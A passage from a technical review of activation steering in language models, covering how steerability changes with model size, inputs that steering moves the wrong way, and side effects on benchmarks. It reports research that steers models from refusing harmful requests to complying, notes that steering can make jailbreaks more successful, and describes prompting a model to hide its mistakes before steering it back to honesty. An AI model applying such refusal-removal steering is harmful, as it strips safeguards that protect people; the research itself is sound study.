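These results show that the choice of method can matter more than a ninefold difference in size, but not that small models are easier to steer in general. Davarmanesh and colleagues compared tokens on the 8-billion-parameter model, so their method may suit it unusually well, just as the original recipe may have suited larger models. On the small model, reading the activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn scored 74.5% for fears, while using a marker two tokens later scored 10.3%. For moods, the later marker scored higher, at 99.0% against 72.5%.

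The strengths that Davarmanesh and colleagues chose suggest that the usable range was narrower in the larger Llama and Qwen2.5 models, as it was in Gemma 3. They generally chose a lowest strength that was just enough to change the response and a highest strength that was enough to spoil it. With graded labels, the highest strength was 1.8 times the lowest for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.45 times for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.3 times for Llama-3.3-70B. In Qwen2.5, it was about 1.6 times at 14 billion parameters and 1.4 times at 32 billion.

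This evidence is weak because the researchers picked the limits by hand and steered 79 layers in the 70-billion-parameter models instead of 31. But it suggests how both sides could be right. A large model may respond well at some strength but tolerate a narrower range of strengths than a small one. A score based only on the best answer would reflect the good response but not the narrow range.

Keeping the best of several answers also favours a model that gets more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 74% of the time, and at least one of ten 89% of the time. In practice, the attempts are far from independent. When Davarmanesh and colleagues gave the small model the longer list of strengths with yes-or-no labels, its average score stayed at 78%, so the longer list doesn't explain the gain from graded labels.

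### Other models and methods

*Do No Harm*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also found a newer model harder to steer. Its experiments used tools from the interpretability company Goodfire to strengthen or weaken the ten features most relevant to concepts such as fairness and empathy. These changes affected Llama 3.3's answers to moral questions much less than Llama 3.1's. Llama 3.3 was also notably more confident in its answers. We would expect this pattern if a fixed push moves a confident model less, but it doesn't prove that confidence was the cause.

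*Mind the Coherence Gap* also used Goodfire's tools, testing automatic feature steering on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Across ten steering goals with 30 prompts each, steering lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still produced less of the desired behaviour than asking for it in the prompt. The post doesn't report its main findings separately for the two sizes. For someone who only wants a certain behaviour, the choice between steering and prompting may matter more than model size.

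In the broadest survey, *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three methods other than CAA on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had each used only a handful of models, and results on this larger set varied substantially.

Of the three methods, only function vectors clearly fit the formula h + αv. Researchers build them from the average outputs of certain attention heads on prompts that contain worked examples, then add them to the residual stream. Task vectors also come from prompts with examples, but they replace an activation instead of adding to it. DoLa compares the next-token predictions that the model would make at an earlier layer and at the last one, and favours tokens whose probability has risen in between, without changing the activations. The survey therefore can't show whether adding a vector for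 refusal or fear works better in large models, though it does give good reason to doubt any claim about steering that comes from one or two models.

### What could explain the disagreement

The four studies that compare sizes most directly differ in almost every choice a researcher has to make:

| | Refusal | OLMo-2 | False facts | 512 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Ali and colleagues | Deshpande and colleagues | *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* | Davarmanesh and colleagues |
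| Models | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion | 7 and 32 billion | Gemma 3, several sizes | Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion |
| Layers steered | One | All | One or a few | Nearly all |
| Strength | The same rule for all models, no sweep | The same ten values for both models | A sweep on each model | A separate list for each model |
| Measure of success | Change in probability of the refusing option | Concept, coherence and diversity, averaged over strengths | Range between a wrong answer and failure at programming | Best answer over all strengths |
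| Larger model | Harder to steer | Usually harder | Harder, and the largest not steerable | Easier or harder, depending on the vector |

Steering strength is the most likely explanation for at least part of the conflict. The two studies that didn't tune it for each model both found that steering worked better in the smaller model, while the study that tuned it and kept the best answer found mixed results. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* did sweep the strength on each model and still found larger models harder to steer, so tuning can't explain the whole conflict. But it measured the width of the usable strength range, which may shrink even if the best result doesn't get worse. None of these studies reports both the best score and the usable range for the same vectors at several model sizes, which would be needed to separate the two effects.

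The kind of concept probably also matters. Experiments on refusal and false facts test whether a vector can move a model away from something that training has firmly fixed, or push it further towards a limit it has almost reached. Steering towards fears, moods and personas only requires the model to play a part, and nothing in its training opposes that. A larger model could therefore be harder to steer away from a fact but just as easy to steer into a persona. Still, the concept can't be the whole explanation, because the order of the Llama models changed between two sets of labels on the same 512 concepts. To test the effect of the kind of concept, researchers could steer one series of models towards both personas and false facts, with vectors built in the same way.

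Steering a single layer changes one of 32 layers in a small Llama model but one of 80 in a large one, so it may understate how well the large model can be steered. Steering every layer may instead steer it too strongly. Davarmanesh and colleagues varied the number of steered layers for 25 concepts, ranking the layers by their attention to the instruction. The 8-billion-parameter model did best when all its layers were steered. Llama-3.3-70B did best with about 70 of its 80 layers steered and almost as well with half.

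This suggests that steering nearly all the layers did not limit the effect in the large Llama model, at least when only the best answer to each question is counted. It is weaker evidence about OLMo-2. Deshpande and colleagues tried steering one layer only in the 7-billion-parameter model and for one concept, where it worked about as well as steering all of them. The best strength was 9.0 for one layer and 0.7 for all layers. Researchers who switched from all layers to one but kept the same set of strengths would wrongly conclude that steering had stopped working.

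The vectors may also be worse in larger models. Wu and Wei found that probes on larger models need fewer labels, but the same may not hold for steering vectors. With graded labels, tripling the data raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 72.5% to 84.3%, which suggests that 400 statements were too few to find a good direction. With yes-or-no labels, extra data barely changed that model's score and slightly lowered Llama-3.3-70B's. Deshpande and colleagues built every vector from 128 pairs, and Ali and colleagues used one recipe for all three sizes. Neither study tested whether its larger models needed more examples or needed them read at a different token.

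A good probe doesn't guarantee a good steering vector. In Marks and Tegmark's work on Llama 2, whether the truth direction had more influence in the larger model depended on how they found the direction. Their results therefore conflict on the effect of model size, as do the results of different steering studies.

The test format may also matter. A multiple-choice answer is one token long, whereas a model that writes 256 tokens can drift back to its normal behaviour partway through. If large models do this more often, steering them will look weaker in long responses than in short ones. But this can't be the only reason larger models seem harder to steer, because Ali and colleagues found a smaller effect in larger models with multiple-choice questions, where drifting back is impossible.

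Differences in training are the least tested explanation. The models in these comparisons differ in more than size, and safety training in particular could make a model harder to steer away from refusal. The Pythia models mostly avoid this problem because they are base models trained on the same data. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that 5 of 23 concept families could be steered in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 9 of 23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, with no further gain after 2.8 billion.

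This suggests that larger models are somewhat easier to steer, but the sample is small. If every family steerable in the smallest model was also steerable in the largest, only four families changed, and all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The gain also ends at 2.8 billion parameters, while most of the conflicting results come from models with 7 to 70 billion.

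## Differences in steering effect from one input to another

A steering vector with a positive average effect can still shift the model away from the target behaviour on many inputs. Suppose a test has five questions, each with a target answer that shows the behaviour and another answer that doesn't. The model gives each answer a logit, a score that it then converts into a probability. The logit difference is the target answer's logit minus the other answer's, so it is positive when the model prefers the target answer.

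| Question | Logit difference before steering | After steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 3.0 | +4.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | +3.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.9 | +1.4 |

The average rises by 1.4, but the change is in the wrong direction on two of the five questions. On question 5, the probability of the target answer falls from 50% to 27%.

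The share of inputs that steering moves the wrong way depends on the average change relative to the spread of the changes. If the changes are normally distributed, a third of them are negative when the average is 0.43 standard deviations above zero, and a sixth when it is 0.97. If the average and the spread both halve in a larger model, the share stays the same. Studies that measure only the average effect at different model sizes therefore can't show whether steering becomes more consistent.

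### Measuring steerability for each input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to analyse this variation input by input. They measured the logit difference m(α) at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. An input's steerability is the slope of that line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope is

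s = Σ α·m(α) / Σ α²

For example, an input with logit differences of −0.8, 0.3 and 1.2 at strengths −1, 0 and 1 has a steerability, or slope, of (0.8 + 1.2)/2 = 1. An anti-steerable input has a negative slope. A dataset's overall steerability is the average of its inputs' slopes, so it doesn't show how they vary.

Tan and colleagues applied CAA to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets. Most of the questions were written by a language model to test traits such as power-seeking. Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. In several datasets, this happened for almost half the inputs.

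The slopes formed one cluster around a high median on the dataset about accepting a new, neutral goal, but two separate clusters on the dataset about preferring a small immediate reward to a larger later one. A badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures, because when Tan and colleagues searched all the layers again for the worst datasets, the best layer was nearly always the one they had used.

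### Steering towards a letter instead of a behaviour

The test format explains some of the failures. The model answers with "A" or "B", and the letter for the target behaviour changes at random between questions. Suppose a vector raises the logit of "A" relative to "B" by 1. It helps when "A" is the target answer and does equal harm when "B" is, so half the inputs are anti-steerable. For the vector to steer correctly, later layers have to combine it with the text of the question to select the letter that matches the behaviour.

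A real steering vector may both favour the target answer and push towards "A". If it adds 0.4 to the target answer on every question and pushes towards "A" by 1, the slope is 1.4 where "A" is the target and −0.6 where "B" is. When each is the target on half the questions, the average slope is 0.4, but half the inputs are anti-steerable and the slopes form two clusters.

Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind even though they had balanced the letters when building the vectors. The vector for accepting a neutral goal worked better when the target answer was "B", and one for self-awareness worked better when it was "A". When the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was usually easier. These biases explained much of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

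This differs from an ordinary preference for one letter, which shifts the logit difference before steering but doesn't change the slope. Correcting that preference therefore doesn't fix the problem.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) provides more direct evidence from function vectors. When the researchers changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new rule. The steering effect didn't reverse with the rule, and part of the effect stayed tied to the same literal label.

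### Does consistency depend on the dataset or the model?

The datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too. The rank correlation between the two models' average steerability on each dataset was 0.77, where 1 would mean they ranked the datasets in the same order. The models differ in size, architecture and training data, so Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

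The two models' rankings were less similar for consistency, with a rank correlation of only 0.47 for the variance of steerability within each dataset. Squaring the correlations shows roughly that one model's ranking accounts for about 59% of the variation in the other's for average steerability, but only 22% for variance. The model therefore seems to matter more for how evenly a vector works than for how well it works on average. The model also mattered in Da Silva and colleagues' survey of other steering methods, where many models didn't improve at all.

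Neither correlation measures the effect of size. If twice as many inputs moved the wrong way in the larger model on every dataset, the datasets would keep the same order and the correlation would still be perfect. Comparing levels instead of ranks wouldn't isolate the effect of size either, because Qwen is both larger and from a different model family. Steering weakened more in Qwen when the prompt changed, for example when the system message was an instruction to behave in the opposite way, but that could be due to Qwen's size, its training or the layer used.

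An appendix adds Gemma-2-2B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and again reports high correlations for average steerability. The large model is labelled Llama 3.1 in the comparison but Llama 2 in the search for the best layer. If it is Llama 2, the study includes two sizes from one family, but the appendix doesn't compare their shares of anti-steerable inputs.

### Directional agreement and separability

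In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the activations that explain why some datasets are harder to steer. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets, building each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 questions. They counted an input as anti-steerable if its logit difference fell at a steering strength of 1.

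This definition can give a different result from the slope. An input with logit differences of −3, 1 and 0 at strengths −1, 0 and 1 has a positive slope of 1.5, but steering at a strength of 1 still moves the logit difference the wrong way, from 1 to 0. Both definitions count an input as anti-steerable even if the change is very small, so the model's answer may not change.

About a third of the inputs moved the wrong way, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun and colleagues then tried seven types of training prompt, made from different combinations of a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. In the thesis that expands on this work, Braun reports that 29% to 43% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. Even on the six most steerable datasets, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%.

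No prompt type was clearly best. The vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but they tended to succeed on the same datasets. Their effects on individual inputs were much less consistent with each other, and the effects of some prompt types were negatively correlated. One vector may therefore steer an input correctly when another vector for the same behaviour steers it the wrong way.

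The thesis and the earlier paper both identify two predictors of reliable steering. The first is directional agreement, the average cosine between the steering vector and the activation difference for each pair of training examples. If two pairs give the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), the steering vector is their mean, (1, 0), and its cosine with each difference is 0.45. The differences (1, 4) and (1, −4) give the same steering vector, but the cosine is only 0.24, so the vector represents the individual pairs much less well.

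Braun also divided the average length of the differences by the length of their mean. This ratio is higher when the differences point in more varied directions, because they partly cancel when averaged. The ratios in the two examples are 2.2 and 4.1. In the real data, the ratio was near 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. Datasets whose differences agreed more in direction had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

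Braun attributes the variation between inputs to some behaviours having no single direction that suits most inputs. More training examples probably wouldn't solve this, because for most datasets a vector built from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500.

The second predictor is separability, which measures how far apart the positive and negative activations are along the steering vector. Braun projected each activation onto the vector and calculated

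d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the means of the two groups and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 2. For bell-shaped groups, this corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 when d′ is 1. Datasets with a higher d′ also had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

At a strength of 1, the CAA vector moves the mean of the negative group exactly onto the mean of the positive group. If both groups are compact, most negative activations land among the positive ones. If the groups are wide and overlap, an activation's position along the vector is only weakly related to the behaviour, so shifting the activation is less likely to have the intended effect.

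Separability can't fully explain why the effects differ, though. The vector moves every activation by the same amount, so the differences arise afterwards, from how later layers use the change and which letter counts as the target. Braun also cautions that the results are correlations, and that both predictors may reflect whether the model represents the behaviour along one consistent direction.

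### Evidence at different model sizes

There appears to be no published study that tracks the share of anti-steerable inputs across a range of sizes in one model family. The closest is by Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, who report how often steering moves the logit difference in the intended direction:

| Model | Baseline steering | Becker and colleagues' method |
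|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 49.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 79.2% | 94.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 70.8% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 53.4% | 61.7% |

The table supports no clear trend with size. Only the two Llama 3.2 models belong to the same release, and the larger one is more consistent, but the baseline does almost as badly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as on the smallest model. Becker and colleagues also don't specify which steering method the baseline uses. Their own method tries five strengths and compares the effects on the logit difference, which gives it several chances to succeed.

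Other studies compare sizes within a family but count concepts or features instead of inputs. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards 24 concepts, such as Paris. A concept passed if its vector made the right words more likely than those of a control concept, the control's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither. From the smallest model to the largest, 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75% of concepts passed.

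Wu and colleagues found no significant trend in the size of the effect either, though their results don't rule out a moderate increase. They chose the layer and strength using a separate set of concepts. With a fixed layer and strength, the pass rate varied between 25% and 88% across models. Each result is an average over several prompts, so a concept could pass even if steering failed on some of those prompts.

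The choice of layer can reverse a comparison between model sizes. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested SAE features related to refusal in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. At layer 20, 12% of the features in the smaller model couldn't be steered at any strength tested, compared with 3% in the larger one. But layer 20 is near the end of the smaller model, which has 26 layers, and near the middle of the larger one, which has 42. At a relative depth of about 0.85 in both, the figures were 27% for the smaller model and 46% for the larger one.

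Two further results also don't measure how the steering effect differs between inputs. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), the peak effect varied about equally across behaviours in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, with standard deviations of 10.1 and 9.5 percentage points. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found a rise in steerable concepts in Pythia, but it identified those concepts by applying a threshold to a predictor of steering, not by counting the inputs on which steering had the intended effect.

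### Would clearer concepts make steering more consistent?

The argument that larger models should have fewer anti-steerable inputs is plausible, but each step has a gap. Probe error falls with size, which suggests that larger models separate concepts better, and in Llama 2 the better-separated datasets were more reliably steerable.

A probe is trained to find the direction that best separates the examples, while CAA always uses the difference between the group means. The groups may overlap along that difference even when a probe separates them perfectly. Clark (2026) argues in *AntiPaSTO* that mean differences give directions that separate examples but don't necessarily control behaviour.

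Braun found that logistic regression separated the two groups of activations almost completely, even on a poorly steerable dataset. This is weak evidence that good probes don't guarantee good steering, because the classifier was tested on the same 1,000 activations it was trained on. Each activation has 4,096 entries, and with that many, a linear classifier can usually separate 1,000 examples even if their labels are random. A test on new examples would be more informative.

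The experiments with different prompts are better evidence against the argument. Adding instructions to the training prompts greatly increased directional agreement but didn't make steering clearly more reliable. The activation differences may have pointed in similar directions because every pair contrasted similar instructions, not because the model represented the behaviour more consistently. A larger model that follows instructions better could show the same increase with no improvement in steering. However, the test questions used the original prompt format, which may have disadvantaged the vectors built from prompts with instructions.

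The relationship Braun found is also between datasets in a single model, and it may not hold between models. A larger model could separate a behaviour more clearly and still have later layers that respond less evenly to the vector. A clearer representation of the behaviour also wouldn't necessarily remove a push towards "A" or "Yes". Larger models might be better at matching the behaviour to the right letter, but none of these studies tests that.

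For a direct test, researchers would steer models of several sizes from one family on the same questions and report the share of anti-steerable inputs alongside d′ and directional agreement. They would use a separate set of questions to choose the layer to steer in each model, and they would report the results by answer letter. They could set the steering strength relative to the typical length of the residual stream vector, as Wu and colleagues do. Raj (2026) also reports strength on this scale in *How Far Can You Steer?*

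The share of anti-steerable inputs should be easier to compare across model sizes than the average effect, because doubling a vector's length roughly doubles each slope but doesn't change its sign, as long as the logit difference changes almost linearly. With 500 questions per dataset, a share near one third has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a difference of more than about 6 points between two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

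If d′ rose with model size but the share of anti-steerable inputs didn't fall, that would count strongly against the argument. If both that share and the overlap fell, that would support it, especially if the same happened in open-ended answers, where a model can't favour a particular answer letter. Running the same test on models of similar size from different families, such as the four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that Raj studied, would show how much the share varies for reasons other than size.

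## Effects of steering on unrelated behaviour

A steering vector that shifts the model's behaviour as intended on every input may still make the model worse at arithmetic, easier to jailbreak or prone to repeating itself. Two studies report that steering damages larger models less. But neither compared models steered to the same intended effect, and in one of them steering did more damage to larger models on a knowledge benchmark. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the damage also depended heavily on the steering method.

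### How researchers measure side effects

Some researchers measure how well a steered model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with an SAE latent for French. In a random sample of texts, the model's predictions improved most on a French text and worsened most on a Dutch one.

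Others measure the perplexity of the steered model's output, which is lower when the unsteered model predicts that output better. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) did this for models steered towards or away from refusing harmful requests. Its results show that a steered model can have a problem even when perplexity is low. Steering towards compliance with harmful requests brought perplexity below its normal level. Llama-3.2-3B sometimes responded to English requests with refusals in other languages, yet its perplexity stayed closer to normal than that of a Qwen model of the same size.

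Benchmarks such as MMLU are easy to score because they have known answers, but they cover only part of what a model does and can miss serious side effects of steering. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, by less than 5%, but the same steering made jailbreaks more successful.

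For open-ended answers, researchers usually have another model judge the quality. The result depends on what is judged, because a model can write fluent sentences and still do a poor job of what the user asked. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, added a fixed vector to Llama-3.3-70B to stop it from insulting people. The judge gave the steered model's replies 90.5 out of 100 for coherence. But on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the steered model won only 6% of comparisons with the unsteered model, where 50% would mean no loss. The researchers steered a slightly later layer for AlpacaEval, which may explain part of the gap.

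The broadest approach is to run many different tests. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use 15 metrics, including tests of fluency, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. For each possible side effect, they subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts, so a positive number means damage. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, rate every response on 67 behaviours, such as empathy, thoroughness and the use of analogies. Many of the changes these tests detect are not damage, but a developer may still not want them.

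### Comparing models at the same intended effect

Side effects generally grow with steering strength, as the loss of coherence in OLMo-2 did. *Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a hypothesis about the reason: small pushes keep activations within the region that the model learned to use in training, while large ones move them outside it, where later layers handle them badly. A model that barely responds to a vector will therefore usually show little damage as well. Suppose that two models give these results, in percentage points:

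| Strength | Small model: gain in target behaviour | Small model: loss on MMLU | Large model: gain in target behaviour | Large model: loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 6 |

At a steering strength of 2, the large model loses only a third as much on MMLU as the small model, but it also shows only a third of the intended effect. Both models lose 6 points on MMLU when steering produces a 30-point gain in the intended behaviour, so the large model is no more resistant to side effects. It needs three times the strength to reach the same gain.

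It is fairer to compare damage at the same intended effect than at the same steering strength, provided both models can reach that effect. Yang and colleagues plot damage against effect for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the larger model, A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength for each token, raised the score for how clearly a response expresses the target concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2. The average loss on the other metrics, after normalization, was 0.12. A comparison by size would also need the smaller model's loss at the same gain.

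Comparing the two models is harder for methods that steer a single layer, because Yang and colleagues used layer 20 in both, and that layer is at a very different relative depth in each. They also found that, on either model, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without causing more side effects.

### Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters

Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to damage from steering. They used CAA to steer traits such as honesty and power-seeking in the chat versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, at strengths from −10 to 10. The steered models answered 540 questions unlike those used to build the vectors, and the unsteered 70-billion-parameter model rated the answers for coherence. As the strength moved away from zero, coherence fell much faster in the smaller model. They suggest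 that larger models learn more robust representations, which are less disrupted by unfamiliar activations.

However, Hao and colleagues compared the models at equal strength rather than equal effect. On multiple-choice questions like those used to make the vectors, steering increased the target behaviour up to a strength of about 2 in the smaller model and about 6 in the larger one, and both reached the same peak. They say the larger model's curve looks like a horizontally stretched version of the smaller one's, much as in the invented table above. In the larger model, one unit of strength may have been a smaller push relative to the length of the activations. On the 540 questions themselves, steering made no obvious difference to the target behaviour in either model, so there was no effect to match.

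Their MMLU results contradict the conclusion more directly. At a strength of 2, they measured how accuracy changed with the number of examples used to build the vector:

| Examples | Change in MMLU score, 8 billion | Change in MMLU score, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 8 | +3.3% | −12.4% |
| 34 | +3.4% | −8.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

The larger model did worse in every row. The gap would probably be wider if the models were compared at strengths that produced the same intended effect, because a strength of 2 is about where that effect peaks in the smaller model but only a third of the way to the peak in the larger one.

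The answer letters may explain some of these losses. A vector built from a single pair contains the difference between answering "A" and answering "B", and MMLU answers are also letters. Averaging over many pairs cancels most of this difference, which fits the sharp improvement over the first few examples. But the letters don't explain why the larger model still lost about 8% with 89 examples. Hao and colleagues also don't explain why coherence and MMLU give opposite results.

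The effect of these vectors on perplexity was measured only in the 8-billion-parameter model, so the results can't show whether steering's side effects depend on model size. The test measured how well the steered model predicted answers written by the unsteered model. At a steering strength of 1, predictions got worse on almost all topics.

### Rotating activations in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters

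Vu and Nguyen steer by rotating activations instead of adding a vector. They choose a plane that contains the refusal direction and the main direction in which estimates of the refusal direction vary between layers. They then rotate each activation's component in this plane to a chosen angle, which leaves the component's length and everything outside the plane unchanged. As the angle goes from 0° to 360°, the model moves from refusing harmful requests to complying with them and back again.

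One study steered six chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families by rotating their activations, and tested them at 10° intervals on six benchmarks cut down to 100 questions each. An adaptive version of the method, which rotates only tokens whose activations already point towards refusal, mostly preserved the scores, except for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored lower on all six benchmarks between 160° and 280°. With the ordinary version, which rotates every token, the two 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text over a wide range of angles. The models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle tested.

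Vu and Nguyen attribute both results to interference. They argue that in a small model the plane contains other features besides refusal, so rotation changes those too. The estimate that overlap shrinks as width grows also implies more interference in narrower models, and a competing feature could lower every benchmark at once. But they didn't identify the competing feature or measure its overlap with the plane. Qwen2.5-14B is 2.5 times as wide as the 3-billion-parameter model, which by that estimate reduces the typical overlap by only 37%. That could eliminate frequent failures only if text breaks down abruptly once interference passes some threshold. Size alone also doesn't determine the damage, since Llama-3.2-3B kept its benchmark scores under adaptive steering.

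These results are better evidence that larger models resist side effects than the coherence scores for Llama 3, because steering clearly moved most of the larger models between refusal and compliance while they stayed coherent. Gemma-2-9B is less informative because its refusals changed the least. The evidence is still limited because Vu and Nguyen compared models at the same angles rather than at the same change in refusal, and only two of the six models were small.

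### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards one of 67 behaviours at a time and measured changes in the other 66. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, about 50 per model. For each vector, the model wrote four responses to each of 96 prompts at each of five steering strengths. Gemma-4-31B rated every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. To calculate the total change in rating over the range of strengths, they fitted a straight line of rating against strength and multiplied the average slope by the width of the range.

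Side effects were common. A steering vector significantly changed 33% of the other behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions in a control test changed ratings by about 0.007. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in each model, with steering making responses either terser or more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative.

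The effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. The cosine between two steering vectors, a common check for side effects, can't capture this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. Steering with a vector that had a low cosine with the refusal direction could still affect refusal.

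Ong and colleagues therefore developed a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. For a vector v that steers towards one behaviour and a probe r that detects another, the predicted side effect is

r·(Wv)

The matrix W estimates how a change at the steered layer will appear four or five layers later. Both W and r come from unsteered text, so the forecast requires no steering. For unseen vectors, the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.35 to 0.39. Among the 10% of effects predicted to be strongest, the method got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

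The forecast predicts the direction of a side effect better than its size, which depends mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes. A behaviour's average response to other vectors predicted the largest effects better than the forecast did. Most of the remaining error came from the probes, so forecasts might improve in larger models, where probes tend to be more accurate. The correlation was slightly higher in the larger Gemma model, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

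Ong and colleagues found side effects on 50% more behaviours in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one, but this may be because they steered the larger model more strongly. They steered both models at a relative depth of just under 0.5. For each vector, they used the widest range of steering strengths that didn't spoil the text, and this range differed between models. On their normalized scale, the limits were 0.008 to 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.02 to 0.1 in the larger one. They therefore compare effect sizes only within each model. Dividing each side effect by the vector's effect on its target behaviour would make the two models easier to compare.

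### Two methods on one large model

Steering can still seriously damage a large model. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to hide its mistakes, then steered it back towards honesty at layer 26 of 80. They took the steering direction from a logistic-regression probe that separates honest responses from dishonest ones. The probe also provides a boundary m, and activations that fall below m along this direction count as dishonest.

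The simplest method adds the same vector to every token. The other two change only tokens whose position p is below the boundary. Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves each of these tokens to one fixed position s on the honest side, a shift of s − p. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) shifts each token by 2α(m − p), in proportion to its distance from the boundary. With m = 0, s = 10 and α = 4, the shifts would be:

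| Token's position, p | Fixed vector of length 10 | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 0.8 |
| −2 | 10 | 12 | 16 |

The methods differ most for tokens just below the boundary, which StTP moves far and StMP hardly moves. In Llama-3.3-70B, tokens in ordinary prompts, including MMLU questions, lay near or below the boundary, even though the prompts had nothing to do with honesty. StTP therefore pushed many of them far to the honest side. The push was large because the researchers had set the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response.

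| Method | Honesty, 0 to 100 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% |
| Fixed vector | 75 | about 69% |
| StTP | 77 | 65.8% |
| StMP | 62 | 78.9% |

StTP lowered MMLU scores by about 16 points and StMP by about 3. Part of this difference arises because StMP had a weaker effect, raising honesty by 38 points where StTP raised it by 53. But StTP lost 0.31 MMLU points for each point of honesty gained, and StMP lost only 0.09. If StMP were strengthened to reach StTP's honesty score, it would still lower MMLU less, unless the loss rises very steeply as honesty approaches that score.

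In the experiment on insults, the fixed vector and StTP were closer to equally effective, scoring 85 and 83 out of 100 for avoiding toxicity. But StTP won at least 44% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the unsteered model at every strength tested, while the fixed vector won the 6% mentioned earlier.

StTP's large loss in Llama under honesty steering did not recur in Qwen3.6-27B, where MMLU accuracy changed by at most about 0.6 points. The smaller model was more robust here, but Herbster and colleagues attribute Llama's loss to where the boundary fell among ordinary tokens. That position could differ between any two models, whatever their size.

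### Equally long pushes in other directions

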